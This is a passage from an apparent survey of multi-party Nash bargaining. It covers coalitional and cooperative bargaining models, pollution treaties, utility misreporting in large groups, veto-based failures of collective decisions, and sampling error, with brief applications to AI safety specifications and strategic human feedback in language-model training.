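Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, derive this treatment from axioms. They adapt scale invariance, contraction independence, continuity and a weak form of Pareto optimality to problems with subgroup options, and add a new "expansion" axiom. The expansion axiom applies when a rule selects x from a choice of only x and y, and no subgroup can block either. It must then be possible to scale up every party's payoff, by the same factors in x and y, so that the rule still selects x while the subgroups' options stay unchanged. The only rules that satisfy all five axioms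 are those that select an unblocked outcome with the largest weighted product of gains, and adding symmetry makes the weights equal.

The same principle applies to individual job offers. *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs 2019) gives an example in which a graduate and an employer divide one dollar of profit. An offer of 0.3 elsewhere leaves the graduate's wage at 0.5, because she would not give up 0.5 to take it, but an offer of 0.6 raises her wage to 0.6.

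### Who proposes, and to whom

Compte and Jehiel also model the negotiation itself. In each period, a randomly chosen party proposes a team and a division of what that team can produce. If every member accepts, the team forms and the game ends. Otherwise, the parties try again in the next period, when everything is worth slightly less. Compte and Jehiel consider stationary equilibria, in which parties do not reward or punish each other for past offers. If such an equilibrium is efficient, its payoffs approach the coalitional Nash solution as the parties become very patient. However, a nonempty core does not guarantee that an efficient equilibrium exists.

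Suppose each party is equally likely to propose in the example where one pair can secure 0.8. Parties 1 and 2 occasionally leave party 3 out of their proposals, and this threat keeps party 3 from holding out for more. They leave it out in about 12 per cent of their proposals if payoffs lose 10 per cent of their value each period, and in about 1.5 per cent if payoffs lose 1 per cent. As the loss approaches zero, the exclusions disappear and expected payoffs approach 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

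*The Nash bargaining solution in general n-person cooperative games* (Okada, 2010) models negotiations in which parties outside a newly formed group keep negotiating among themselves. After each rejection, talks end for good with a small probability. If every proposer includes everybody, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution as this probability goes to zero, and each party's weight is its chance of being the proposer. The disagreement point is what the parties would get by acting separately in their own interests.

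Okada proves that, apart from borderline cases, an equilibrium in which parties always propose the full group can exist only if the Nash solution is in the core. The same condition must hold for any parties who remain after others have made a deal. In the example, parties 1 and 2 would together get 2/3 from the Nash solution but 0.8 by themselves, so this equilibrium does not exist. Okada's condition is therefore stricter than that of Compte and Jehiel, who allow exclusions as long as they become rare in the limit.

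When the core is empty, the procedure may still have an equilibrium, but the full group need not form. Okada cites Baron and Ferejohn's model of majority voting, in which every smallest possible majority is equally likely to form. With 101 equally placed parties and negligible losses from delay, each party expects 1/101 if talks continue, so a proposer can win 50 votes by offering 1/101 for each. The proposer keeps 51/101, and the other 50 parties get nothing. Before the proposer is chosen at random, each party's expected payoff equals its Nash share of 1/101, but the actual division is very unequal.

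Vohra and Ray avoid an empty core in another way, by limiting which threats count: a departing group must divide its payoff by the same coalitional Nash rule. Suppose any two of three parties can secure 0.8, which is above the 2/3 limit beyond which the core is empty. A departing pair must then take 0.4 each. The division (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) survives because no pair following this rule can give both members more than they already have. Everybody joins the agreement, although one of three identical parties gets half as much as the others. That party could offer one of the others 0.45 and keep 0.35. Vohra and Ray rule this out because the new pair would not follow the common rule, but the party receiving 0.2 has a strong reason to make such an offer.

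### When the rest of the world reacts

So far, a subgroup's options have not depended on what outsiders do. With a shared decision, those options usually do depend on outsiders, so the definition of the core needs an assumption about how outsiders react. Older definitions assume that a departing group expects the others to harm it as much as they can, even if they would also hurt themselves. Okada instead assumes that the remaining parties choose the Nash solution for their own smaller problem.

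He illustrates the difference with a three-person prisoner's dilemma. If all cooperate, each gets 2, and if all defect, each gets 1. When one defects, the other two do best to defect as well, so the defector ends up with 1 and full cooperation is stable. If general defection instead gives everyone −1, the other two would rather toss a coin over which of them cooperates, and the defector gets 3. Making general defection worse therefore makes full cooperation unstable, because the other two can no longer credibly threaten to defect in response.

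In an example from Vohra and Ray, each of three countries chooses an amount z of pollution control, which benefits every country by z. If the countries are identical, the cost to the country choosing z is z³/3. A group chooses the amounts that maximize its members' total payoff and can divide that payoff freely.

| Agreement | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.67 |
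| Two countries | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| All three | 3.46 | – |

Each country does slightly better by leaving the full agreement while the other two cooperate than by staying in it. The other two would keep cooperating, since each gets 2.89 together and 2.67 apart. The full agreement produces 10.39, which is enough to pay one country to stay but not all three, who would need 10.49 in total. Only two countries therefore cooperate, and the total falls by about 11 per cent.

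Whether every country signs depends on whether those left behind could keep cooperating, which can change with each additional party. By the same reasoning, four identical countries get 5.33 each in a full agreement. If one leaves, the other three cannot hold together, for the reason just given, and split into a pair and a single country. The country that left then gets only 4.50, and two countries that left together would get 4.71 each, so the full agreement of four is stable. With five countries, full agreement fails again, because a country that leaves can rely on the other four to stay together and gets 8.67, compared with 7.45 inside.

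Vohra and Ray find other patterns among firms. When three identical firms race to make a discovery, two that stay together overpower the third, so the threat to the full consortium comes from pairs. The consortium survives but divides its payoff unequally. In a cartel of three identical firms, one firm's departure makes the other two split up as well, so the firm gains nothing by leaving. In larger cartels the remaining firms may stay together, and then sometimes only a partial cartel can last.

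### Markets as the number of traders grows

In an exchange economy, copying the parties makes the core smaller but does not empty it. Suppose k farms sell grain to k mills. If a farms and b mills trade only with one another, their total gain, measured in money, is at most

16ab/(3a + b).

One farm and one mill can gain 4 together. At the market price, the farm gains 1 and the mill gains 3. When there are many farms and mills, each of these gains is roughly what one more farm or one more mill, respectively, adds to the total gain.

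With one farm and one mill, any division of the 4 is in the core, and the Nash solution gives each party 2. With two farms and two mills, giving each party 2 is no longer in the core, because one farm and two mills would receive 6 in total but could make 6.4 by trading separately.

| Farms and mills | Farm's gain in the core | Coalitional Nash: farm, mill | Ordinary Nash: farm, mill |
|---|---|---|---|
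| 1 of each | 0 to 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 2 of each | 0.57 to 1.60 | 1.60, 2.40 | 2, 2 |
| 10 of each | 0.92 to 1.08 | 1.08, 2.92 | 2, 2 |
| 100 of each | 0.992 to 1.008 | 1.01, 2.99 | 2, 2 |

As k grows, the core shrinks to the market outcome, so every bargaining rule that selects from the core approaches that outcome. The ordinary Nash solution stays at (2, 2) because it lets every trader veto all trade, including trade between others.

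A small group of farms and mills can do what the full group does on a smaller scale, but it can't take what outsiders produce, so the core does not disappear as it does under majority rule. This result depends on goods that people can trade in small groups, and it is little help when a whole population has to live under one emissions limit or building code.

Talamàs studies markets in which parties of each type keep arriving and choose their partners. Each type ends up with the largest Nash share it can get in any group, provided the other members get at least their equilibrium payoffs. In his example, a chef and a restaurant manager can produce 80, a chef and a high-end maître d'hôtel 100, a cook and a manager 50, and a cook and a maître d'hôtel 60. The chef and the maître d'hôtel get 50 each. The manager works with a chef and gets the remaining 30, and the cook works with a manager and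 gets the remaining 20.

These payoffs are unique, although each depends on what others could earn elsewhere. If the chef and the maître d'hôtel could produce 104, they would get 52 each, the manager would drop to 28 and the cook would rise to 22. A small rise in what the cook and manager produce together would benefit only the cook. Talamàs notes that the corresponding condition with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not always give unique payoffs.

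### Offers under unanimity

Even when no subgroup can act alone, modelling the negotiation step by step becomes harder with more than two parties. In the standard two-party model (Rubinstein 1982), party 1 proposes a division, and party 2 either accepts or makes a counteroffer in the next period. They alternate until one accepts, and each period of delay multiplies utilities by a factor δ below 1. In the only equilibrium with credible threats, they agree immediately. If both value money linearly, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other party gets δ/(1 + δ).

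The connection with the Nash solution comes from the responder's choice. Each responder accepts exactly δ times the utility it would get by proposing next. The product of the two parties' utilities, called the Nash product, is therefore the same whichever party proposes, and equals δ times the product of their utilities as proposers. The two possible agreements thus lie on either side of the point where the Nash product is largest, and both approach that point, the Nash solution, as δ approaches 1.

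With three or more parties who must all accept, the outcome is no longer unique. Suppose the parties expect a particular division of one unit, and a proposer offers a different one to keep more for itself. At least one of the n − 1 responders then gets less than 1/(n − 1). If the parties expect that responder to receive the entire unit after a refusal, it refuses whenever δ is at least 1/(n − 1). The proposer therefore gains nothing by changing the offer, and whatever division the parties expected stands. The required δ falls as the number of parties grows, from 1/2 with three parties to about 0.01 with a hundred, so in large groups almost any degree of patience allows every possible division.

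Most theorists respond by assuming stationary strategies, which Okada defends as the simplest and the easiest for parties to coordinate on. Krishna and Serrano (1996) instead change the rules. Serrano explains in his survey that they let anyone who accepts an offer leave with its share, while the proposer continues with those who refused and represents those who accepted. Nobody can then punish a party for accepting, so the equilibrium is unique for any number of parties, and it approaches the Nash solution as δ approaches 1. Lensberg's consistency axiom inspired this exit rule, and the rule has the same difficulty as the axiom, because an acceptor's share must be secure before everyone has agreed.

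Stationary strategies do not always lead to the Nash solution either. In *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space*, Kultti and Vartiainen (2009) study parties who take turns making proposals in a fixed order, where a proposal passes only if everyone accepts it. If the frontier of the feasible set is smooth, every stationary equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks. Their counterexample, whose frontier is not smooth, has the same feasible set as the town with the disputed plot, where there are two claimants and one resident who only wants water. The Nash solution gives them (1/2, 1/2, 1), but the equilibrium approaches (1/3, 2/3, 1).

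The order of speaking explains the difference. When claimant 2 refuses an offer from claimant 1, she proposes next. When claimant 1 refuses an offer from claimant 2, he has to wait while the third resident takes a turn, so he loses twice as much from the delay. Shorter turns reduce both losses but leave their ratio at two to one.

In a town of n residents, the same kind of equilibrium gives claimant 1 a share of m/n, where m is the number of turns from his proposal to claimant 2's. If claimant 2 proposes right after him in a rotation of a million, claimant 1 gets a millionth of the plot. If they propose half a rotation apart, each gets half. The order of proposers therefore determines the division, even if a clerk who knew nothing of the dispute set that order by listing residents by street. Selecting proposers at random with equal chances, as in Okada's procedure, removes this effect.

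### More parties with and without more resources

In *Bargaining with many players*, Kultti and Vartiainen (2008) hold the time between offers fixed and let the number of parties grow. All parties must accept a proposal, and the first to refuse makes the next one. In the stationary equilibrium, the proposer gets d more than it would accept as a responder. Each responder i gets the amount xᵢ that makes it indifferent between xᵢ now and xᵢ + d in the next period.

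Kultti and Vartiainen note that if the resource stays fixed, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as parties join. This happens because everyone's share becomes tiny, and utility is practically linear over tiny amounts. The reasoning requires utility functions with a finite slope at zero, so it does not apply to √x, the candidate country's utility in the tariff example. If half the parties have utility x and half have √x, the ratio of the first type's share to the second's stays at (1 + δ)/δ however many parties there are, while the ratio under the Nash solution is 2.

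The outcome changes if each new group of parties is a copy of the original one and brings its own unit of the resource. Individual shares then stay large enough for the curvature of utility to matter. There is still only one proposer, so its extra d becomes negligible when spread over all the groups. Each group ends up dividing its own unit into shares x₁, …, xₙ that add up to 1 and satisfy the same indifference condition.

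Suppose each group has one party with utility x and one with utility x/(1 + x), which flattens as its share grows.

| Case | Party with utility x | Party with utility x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed resource, many copies: bargaining and Nash, share of each type | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copies bring resources, δ = 0.5: bargaining | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Copies bring resources, δ = 0.9: bargaining | 0.60 | 0.40 |
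| Copies bring resources: Nash | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Adding copies removes the advantage of proposing first for nearly everybody, but not the effect of impatience. A refusal still delays agreement by a full period, and the delay does more harm to the party whose utility flattens, because the extra d it would get as proposer is worth less to it. The result approaches the Nash solution only if the periods also become short.

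Kultti and Vartiainen interpret this limit as a market for the right to propose first. In a single group with one unit to divide, an arbitrator sells the right to a member and adds the payment to the resource. At a price of d, nobody prefers buying the right to letting someone else buy it. With δ = 0.5, the price is 2/3, so the parties bargain over 5/3 units. If the party with utility x buys the right, it pays 2/3 and receives 4/3, which leaves it with 2/3, the same as it gets if the other party buys. Two people and an arbitrator can thus reproduce the outcome of a negotiation among millions, provided the millions are copies who bring their own resources.

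### A specification and a smaller club

Suppose ten institutions could gain 10 units in total from a common safety specification for AI systems, and can compensate one another. The Nash solution gives each institution 1 unit. Whether that division would last depends on what a smaller group could gain from its own deal.

If six particular institutions could secure 5 units by certifying one another's systems, the outcome would not change, since they already get 6. If they could secure 9, the coalitional Nash solution would give them 1.5 each and leave 0.25 for each of the other four. If any six could secure 9, the core would be empty, because under every division some group of six could do better on its own. Making unanimity binding would restore stability, but it would also let each institution block a deal again.

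Institutions that want to use the Nash product therefore have to estimate what subgroups could achieve, as well as each party's utility. Twenty institutions can form more than a million subgroups, so checking them one at a time is impractical. The task is manageable if what a subgroup could achieve depends mainly on how many developers, regulators and cloud providers it contains.

Whether the main danger is exclusion or free-riding depends on who benefits from the specification. Access to a shared certification scheme can be limited to members, so a strong club may leave others out. A limit on systems that could help someone make a pathogen also protects outsiders, as pollution control does, so institutions may stay out and benefit from restrictions that others accept. Changing the weights in the product does not solve this free-riding problem, because in the pollution example no division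 of the total would keep all three countries in.

The three countries could stay together if their treaty had a clause ending it as soon as one of them left. A country would then get 2.67 by leaving, instead of 3.50, so it would do better to stay and get 3.46. But the other two would each gain 0.22 by ignoring the clause and continuing to cooperate as a pair. Such a clause in a specification would deter institutions from leaving only if the remaining ones could commit to ending their own cooperation.

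## Misreporting utilities in large groups

All the rules so far take the parties' utilities as known. In practice an arbitrator has to ask for them, and a party can sometimes get more by lying. It can misreport the scale of its utility, its shape, or the utility it would have without an agreement. (Registering under several names also pays under the Nash solution, but that is a lie about identity.)

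Misreporting the scale of a utility, meaning its unit of measurement, does not change the outcome under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but it does under the other rules. In the tariff negotiation, the Union wants a low tariff. Under the utilitarian rule, it gains by doubling its reported utility, which lowers the tariff. Doubling raises the tariff under the egalitarian rule, so there the Union would instead report half its true utility, which lowers the tariff from 0.38 to 0.17.

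The shape of a party's utility function is how quickly its utility levels off, which reflects its aversion to risk. Shape also affects the outcome under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and most of the early research was about parties misreporting it.

### Reporting games between two parties

Kıbrıs models the tariff negotiation as a game in which each side chooses what utility to report, and the Nash solution then determines the tariff.

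| Candidate's report | Union reports 1 − t | Union reports √(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| √t | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The candidate wants a high tariff and does better by reporting t, whatever the Union reports. If its true utility is √t, it gains by hiding its risk aversion. The Union does best by reporting 1 − t, which is its true utility in the example so far. With these reports, the tariff is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

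Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, found the same pattern for any two parties who divide a single good under the Nash solution. If the parties may only report risk-averse or risk-neutral utilities, each does best to report a linear utility, and each gets half the good. The Nash solution maximises the sum of the logarithms of the reported utilities, so it favours a party whose reported utility v rises steeply relative to its level, as measured by v′(x)/v(x), where x is the party's share. For a concave utility that starts at zero, this ratio is at most 1/x, and a linear utility reaches that limit at every x.

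Equal division favours the more risk-averse party. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that a risk-averse party has room to lie, while a risk-neutral party's best report is already the truth. He also questions why a party willing to lie would not claim to love risk. If parties can make that claim, and a coin toss for the whole good settles any case where their claims make the feasible set non-convex, neither has a single best report. Every efficient division that both prefer to the coin toss can then be an equilibrium. In the tariff negotiation, this means any tariff from 1/4 to 1/2 can be an equilibrium. A party that can commit to its report first can choose the equilibrium it likes best.

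In Sobel's (1981) *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, two parties divide several goods, so they can also lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel showed that one equilibrium gives the same outcome as an ordinary market in which each party starts with half of each good. The result holds for a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

If party 2 reports the market value of the goods it receives as its utility, it gets at least half of the total value, because these rules guarantee each of two parties at least half of its maximum reported utility. Party 1 can then get at most the other half, whatever it reports, so it can do no better than the bundle it would buy at market prices with half of the total income. If party 1 also reports market values, party 2 is in the same position, and neither gains by changing its report.

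### Private goods with many parties

Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended this to any number of parties who bring their own goods. He assumed that everyone prefers having some of every good to going without one. If the parties report linear utilities and nobody gains by changing their report, the outcome is a market outcome for their true preferences. This holds under every Pareto optimal rule that leaves nobody worse off than with their own goods. The Nash solution and relative leximin would therefore have the same set of equilibria with linear reports, even if they gave different outcomes for honest reports. The result doesn't explain how a million people would find the right prices to report. Gómez also notes that Sobel had already found other equilibria with nonlinear reports.

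In a large market, people have little reason to lie. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* credits Roberts and Postlewaite (1976) with the first major analysis of how the incentive to misreport changes as the number of people grows, and lists later proofs that honesty becomes approximately optimal in large exchange economies. For example, suppose everyone starts with one unit of bread and one of wine. Half of them want to spend 80 per cent of their income on bread and the rest on wine, and the other half want the reverse. With two people, the bread lover can raise her utility by 5 per cent if she pretends to want to spend only 60 per cent on bread, because this makes bread cheaper. With a thousand people, the best such lie raises her utility by only about 0.00001 per cent.

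Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a test for any procedure. A procedure passes if a party does best by reporting truthfully when it treats prices, or statistics that work like prices, as unaffected by its own report. Truthful reporting is then approximately optimal in a large enough market.

The Nash solution fails this test even for dividing money. Suppose a million parties each contribute one unit. Half get utility x from x units of money, and the other half get √x. The Nash solution gives 4/3 to each party with utility x and 2/3 to each party with utility √x. If one party with utility √x claims to have utility x, its share doubles to 4/3. With only two parties, the same lie would raise its share from 2/3 to 1. The liar gains more in the large group because its extra money comes from so many others that their shares barely change. If every party with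 utility √x lies this way, the money is again divided equally, with one unit for each party.

As the number of parties grows, one party's false report does almost no harm to the others, but that party may still gain by lying. Under the Nash solution, a false report about its attitude to risk can get it more of the same good, whereas a false report under market trading gets it a bundle it likes less.

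### One shared decision

In a shared decision, nobody can take a larger private share, so a liar can gain only by changing the outcome for everyone. In the town with the new power plant, suppose the opponent gains 1 − s when the plant runs at level s, and the other 999,999 residents each gain s. Everyone's true gain is 0 if they fail to agree. The table shows the opponent's true gain under honest and false reports.

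| Rule | Honest report | False scale | False disagreement utility of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.9000001 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Egalitarian | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Utilitarian, with nobody below disagreement | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the third column, the opponent reports a thousandth of her true gains under the egalitarian rule and two million times her true gains under the utilitarian rule. Under the Nash solution, scaling her reported gains up or down does not change the outcome, and she cannot gain by claiming to be risk-averse either.

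The Nash solution limits the damage from such lies in general. Let o be the outcome it would choose for the other n − 1 parties alone, and let y be the outcome after one party's false report. The test of proportional changes implies that the ratios of each party's reported gain at o to its reported gain at y add up to at most n. If the liar does not claim to be worse off at o than without an agreement, its ratio is not negative, so the others' ratios average at most n/(n − 1). A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary average, so the lie lowers the geometric mean of the others' gains by at most a fraction 1/n of its value at o. If m parties lie together, the limit is m/n.

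The proof fails if the liar claims that o is worse for it than no agreement. In the town, the opponent can falsely claim that her utility without an agreement would be 0.9. Her reported gain is then 0.1 − s, like that of the resident with the lung condition, and the plant again runs just below a tenth of its capacity.

If the opponent falsely claims a disagreement utility of D in a group of n, her true gain rises by D × (1 − 1/n), so the lie benefits her more in a larger group. With D = 0.9, the increase is 0.45 in a group of two and almost 0.9 in a group of a million. The increase grows because honest bargaining gives her less in a large group, while her veto is worth the same at any group size.

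Other residents can make false claims too. If one supporter insists on at least 0.5 and the opponent on at least 0.9, no operating level satisfies both, and the old plant stays. The most extreme claim on each side determines whether an agreement is possible, and with a million residents, at least one is likely to demand too much. The risk of breakdown may discourage exaggeration when there are two parties. In Nash's model of demands, which Kıbrıs describes, two parties each name the utility they want, and incompatible demands lead to disagreement with some probability. As that probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

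An arbitrator can check some claims about fallbacks. For example, a developer that says it could profitably deploy an AI system without an agreed specification can show its contracts and accounts. But it is hard to check how much a resident would mind the outcome without an agreement, even if everyone knows what that outcome would be.

### Private values and a veto for everyone

Compensation might help, since those who gain from a decision could pay those who lose. Kıbrıs also studied parties who bargain over how much of a shared good to produce and how to divide the cost. Under conditions similar to those for private goods, the equilibria in which parties report linear utilities are efficient. Each party pays its own price per unit, the prices add up to the cost per unit, and at those prices everyone wants the same amount.

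These equilibria depend on every party being decisive. The reported values of one more unit add up exactly to its cost. If any one party reported slightly less, the shared good would no longer appear worth its cost, and a Pareto optimal rule that leaves nobody worse off would produce none of it. This gives a party a strong reason not to understate its value, but only if it knows exactly what all the others will report.

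Parties rarely know that much about one another. The theorem of Mailath and Postlewaite, that large groups almost never approve a worthwhile change when everyone has a veto and values are private, rests on these conditions:

- Each party privately knows what the decision is worth to it, which may be a positive or negative amount, and the values are independent.
- A party's utility is this value plus any money it receives or minus any it pays.
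- Compensation has to come from within the group.
- Each party can refuse if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose.

The result holds under any procedure for collecting reports and setting payments. Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which the probability of "yes" goes to zero even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient, so the failure does not require doubt about whether the decision is worthwhile.

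Suppose each resident of a large town has a three-in-four chance of gaining 1 from a new plant and a one-in-four chance of losing 1. Building the plant almost certainly raises total utility, by about half a unit per resident. The town asks all residents whether they would gain or lose. If few enough report a loss, the town builds the plant and pays 1 to each person who reported one. Those who report a gain share the cost of these payments, which comes to about 1/3 each if a quarter of residents report a loss.

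A resident who gains 1 can report a loss instead. If the plant still goes ahead, she avoids the payment and receives 1. The lie hurts her only if her report stops the plant. With ten residents, the chance that a single report decides whether the plant is built can be as high as 30 per cent, depending on how many reported losses the town allows. With a thousand, it is at most 2.9 per cent, and with a million at most 0.09 per cent. In the town of a million, residents do better by reporting honestly only if the total chance of building is below about 0.2 per cent. If the town sets a higher chance, people who gain will claim to lose, and there won't be enough money to pay everyone who asks for compensation.

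Lehrer and Neeman calculate how fast the chance of agreement falls in a similar example, where each resident's value is correlated with those of the immediate neighbours. They assume a fixed limit on what anyone can be made to pay and a procedure that treats everyone alike. With n residents, the highest possible chance of agreement then falls in proportion to 1/√n, so multiplying the number of residents by a hundred cuts it to about a tenth.

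Removing one of the conditions can change the result. If nobody had a veto, the town could build the plant because it knows that most residents would gain, but about a quarter would lose and receive no compensation. If the town can exclude people who don't pay, which is possible with a toll road but not with an emissions limit, fewer people will understate their gains, and large groups can succeed under some conditions.

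It also matters whether people's values are independent. Lehrer and Neeman describe a group in which everyone is certain to have the same value, either 1 or −1. If one report differs from the rest, somebody must have lied, so the group can deter lying by fining everyone. They consider this unrealistic for a large society, where people differ and knowing one person's value reveals almost nothing about the average. They conclude that large populations need smaller groups to collect information and carry out decisions, and mention this as a possible reason for representative democracy. Each of ten representatives is far more likely to be decisive than each of a million residents, but the representatives first have to find out what their constituents want.

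### Contributions to shared projects

Misreporting is less of a problem when people fund shared projects that cannot harm any of them, so nobody needs compensation or a veto. Suppose contributors pool their money and apply the weighted Nash solution, with each party's weight equal to its contribution. A party's utility is the sum, over all projects, of the amount spent on the project times how much the party values it.

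At the Nash outcome, each contribution can be divided among the projects in proportion to the utility that each project gives the contributor. For each project, these amounts add up to what the fund spends on it, so no one's money has to go to a project they consider worthless.

Joining also raises a contributor's utility from the projects at least in proportion to the growth of the fund. If the budget shares chosen after she joined were worse for her than the earlier ones, the rule would have kept the earlier shares, because they would also be at least as good for the others by the measure it maximises. Her contribution therefore never moves the shares against her, and it makes the fund larger. She may still prefer to keep the money if she values private spending more, so the argument applies better to donors who have already decided to give than to taxpayers who would rather not.

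A party can still gain by lying about which projects it values. Suppose four parties give one unit each. Party 1 benefits from projects A and B, party 2 only from B, party 3 only from C, and party 4 from A and C.

| Party 1's report | Spent on A | Spent on B | Spent on C | Party 1's true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits from A and B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Benefits only from A | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

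Party 1 hides its interest in B because party 2 will make sure B gets some money anyway. The lie raises party 1's benefit by 25 per cent. With 250,000 parties of each kind, the same lie raises the liar's benefit by only about 0.1 per cent. Here, unlike in the division of money, a larger group removes most of the incentive to lie, because the liar shares every project with many others and cannot claim a fallback that blocks the decision.

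### Strategic feedback in language-model training

Developers of language models collect preference reports on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones people preferred. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey of such methods by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), points out that groups with conflicting values may report their preferences strategically to influence the final model.

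The survey lists three studies from 2025 on this problem. *RLHF Game* and *Dynamic Bayesian Game* examine ways to encourage truthful reports and to weight the people who give them. *BIG* analyses how several parties try to influence a model strategically. Cai and colleagues conclude that combining different groups' preferences is a problem of designing incentives as well as choosing what to maximise. They treat these studies separately from methods that maximise a welfare or bargaining objective, and note that the behaviour of those methods depends strongly on the objective chosen.

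If a developer used the Nash solution, one dishonest person among a million could do little harm by misreporting the scale or shape of their utilities. A coordinated group of 100,000 could lower the geometric mean of the others' gains by up to 10 per cent. The choice of disagreement point could matter more. If the developer used the existing model as the fallback and promised that no group would do worse than under it, a group of any size could block most changes by falsely rating the existing model's answers above almost every alternative.

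## Estimating the outcome from a sample of a large population

Even if everyone is honest, nobody can ask a million people how much they would gain from every possible agreement. An arbitrator has to apply the rule to a sample, using answers that contain errors.

The utilitarian rule needs only the average utility of each outcome. If gains lie between 0 and 1, about 740 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average gain from one outcome to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. The Nash solution needs the average logarithm of the gains, which is harder to estimate because logarithms fall without limit as gains approach 0. Maximin needs the lowest gain in the population, which the lowest gain in a sample can overestimate but never underestimate.

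The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also needs each party's ideal utility, so the arbitrator must find each party's best outcome. Errors in the parties' answers inflate the estimates of ideal utility. Suppose a party would gain 0.5 from each of 100 outcomes, and its answers have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its highest answer will be about 0.63 on average. A party with an inflated ideal utility appears to get a smaller fraction of it, so the rule gives that party more.

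### Groups missing from the sample

If a group makes up a fraction q of a large population, a random sample of m people misses it with probability (1 − q)^m. For a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, a sample of 1,000 misses it with probability 0.37. The sample must have about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member of the group.

Suppose 1,000 of the town's million residents oppose the new power plant, and the rest each gain s, the level at which it runs. If the opponents each gain 1 − s, they never have a reason to refuse. If they each gain 0.1 − s, they veto any level above 0.1. In both cases, every rule gives full capacity when the sample contains no opponents.

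| Rule | Correct level if opponents gain 1 − s | Correct level if opponents gain 0.1 − s | Level from a sample without opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.999 | 0.0999 | 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, maximin | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Utilitarian, with nobody below disagreement | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

When the opponents have no reason to refuse, leaving them out of the sample changes the Nash outcome by only 0.001. If the sample of 1,000 contains k opponents, the Nash level is 1 − k/1,000, so chance variation in k also has little effect. Under maximin, the level is 0.5 whether the sample contains one opponent or fifty, and jumps to 1 if it contains none. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution behaves like maximin because it depends on which interests are present, not on how many people share them.

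When the opponents have a veto, the Nash outcome is just as wrong as the others, and a random sample is a poor way to find vetoes. If only one of the town's million residents has a veto, the town must ask 950,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including her. If nobody in a sample of 1,000 objects to a proposal, the town can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of residents would object, which could still be almost 3,000 people. The town could instead publish the proposal and invite objections, but then it has to judge which are genuine.

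### Sampling each group separately

If the arbitrator knows which groups exist, stratified sampling avoids missing them. The town could ask 100 of the 1,000 opponents and 900 other residents, then weight each group's answers by its share of the population. The weighted Nash level is 0.999, the same as for the whole town. Without the weights it would be 0.9, because opponents make up a tenth of the sample.

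The number of people to ask in each group depends on the rule. The Nash solution gives a gain g weight 1/g, so if the answers are equally noisy, a group that gains 0.1 needs 25 times as many answers as one that gains 0.5 to estimate the average logarithm of the gain equally precisely. For maximin, the arbitrator should concentrate on the groups that might be worst off.

The groups given the most priority may be those with the least data. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) trained classifiers to predict incomes while limiting the harm from errors across five racial groups. The classifiers performed worse on new people than on the training data, especially for small groups. This gap generally widened as the objective gave more priority to the groups with the largest errors.

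Stratification doesn't help with groups that nobody thought to list. It also can't find a single person with a veto unless her address or medical history puts her in a group that the arbitrator samples completely.

### Errors in the answers

Suppose a person's true gain is g and the reported gain is g + e, where the error e averages zero and has standard deviation σ. For small errors,

log(g + e) ≈ log g + e/g − e²/(2g²).

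The middle term averages zero, but the last one averages −σ²/(2g²), so the logarithm is too low on average. With σ = 0.05, the bias is −0.005 if g is 0.5 and −0.125 if g is 0.1. If the errors are normally distributed, about 2 per cent of people who gain 0.1 report a loss, which has no logarithm.

This bias remains however many people are asked, because the logarithm of each person's answer is biased. An arbitrator can reduce it by asking each person several times and averaging their answers before taking the logarithm, or by averaging over a group. If 100 people all gain 0.1, averaging their answers reduces the bias from −0.125 to about −0.001. But averaging over a group hides inequality within it. If half the members gain 0.1 and half gain 0.9, their average gain is 0.5, but the geometric mean, which the Nash solution uses, is only 0.3.

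Noise also increases the weight on small gains. In the region with the television channel, the smaller language group has a tenth of the residents and gets 0.1 of the airtime under the Nash solution. If half the residents in each group overstate their gain from every division by 0.05 and the other half understate it by 0.05, the smaller group's share rises to 0.119.

If the smaller group had only 0.1 per cent of the residents, the same errors would raise its share from 0.001 to just over 0.05. With any less airtime, members who understate their gains would seem worse off than without a channel. Noise can thus create vetoes that nobody has. A larger sample makes this worse because it includes more extreme errors. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the most pessimistic answer is typically about 0.16 too low among 1,000 people and 0.24 too low among a million.

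### Floors and added constants

Analysts can prevent such false vetoes by adding a constant to every gain, or by raising any gain below a floor to that floor. Both methods change the outcome even when the answers are accurate. The table shows the smaller language group's airtime when its true Nash share is 0.1.

| Constant or floor | Airtime with the constant added | Airtime with the floor |
|---|---|---|
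| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

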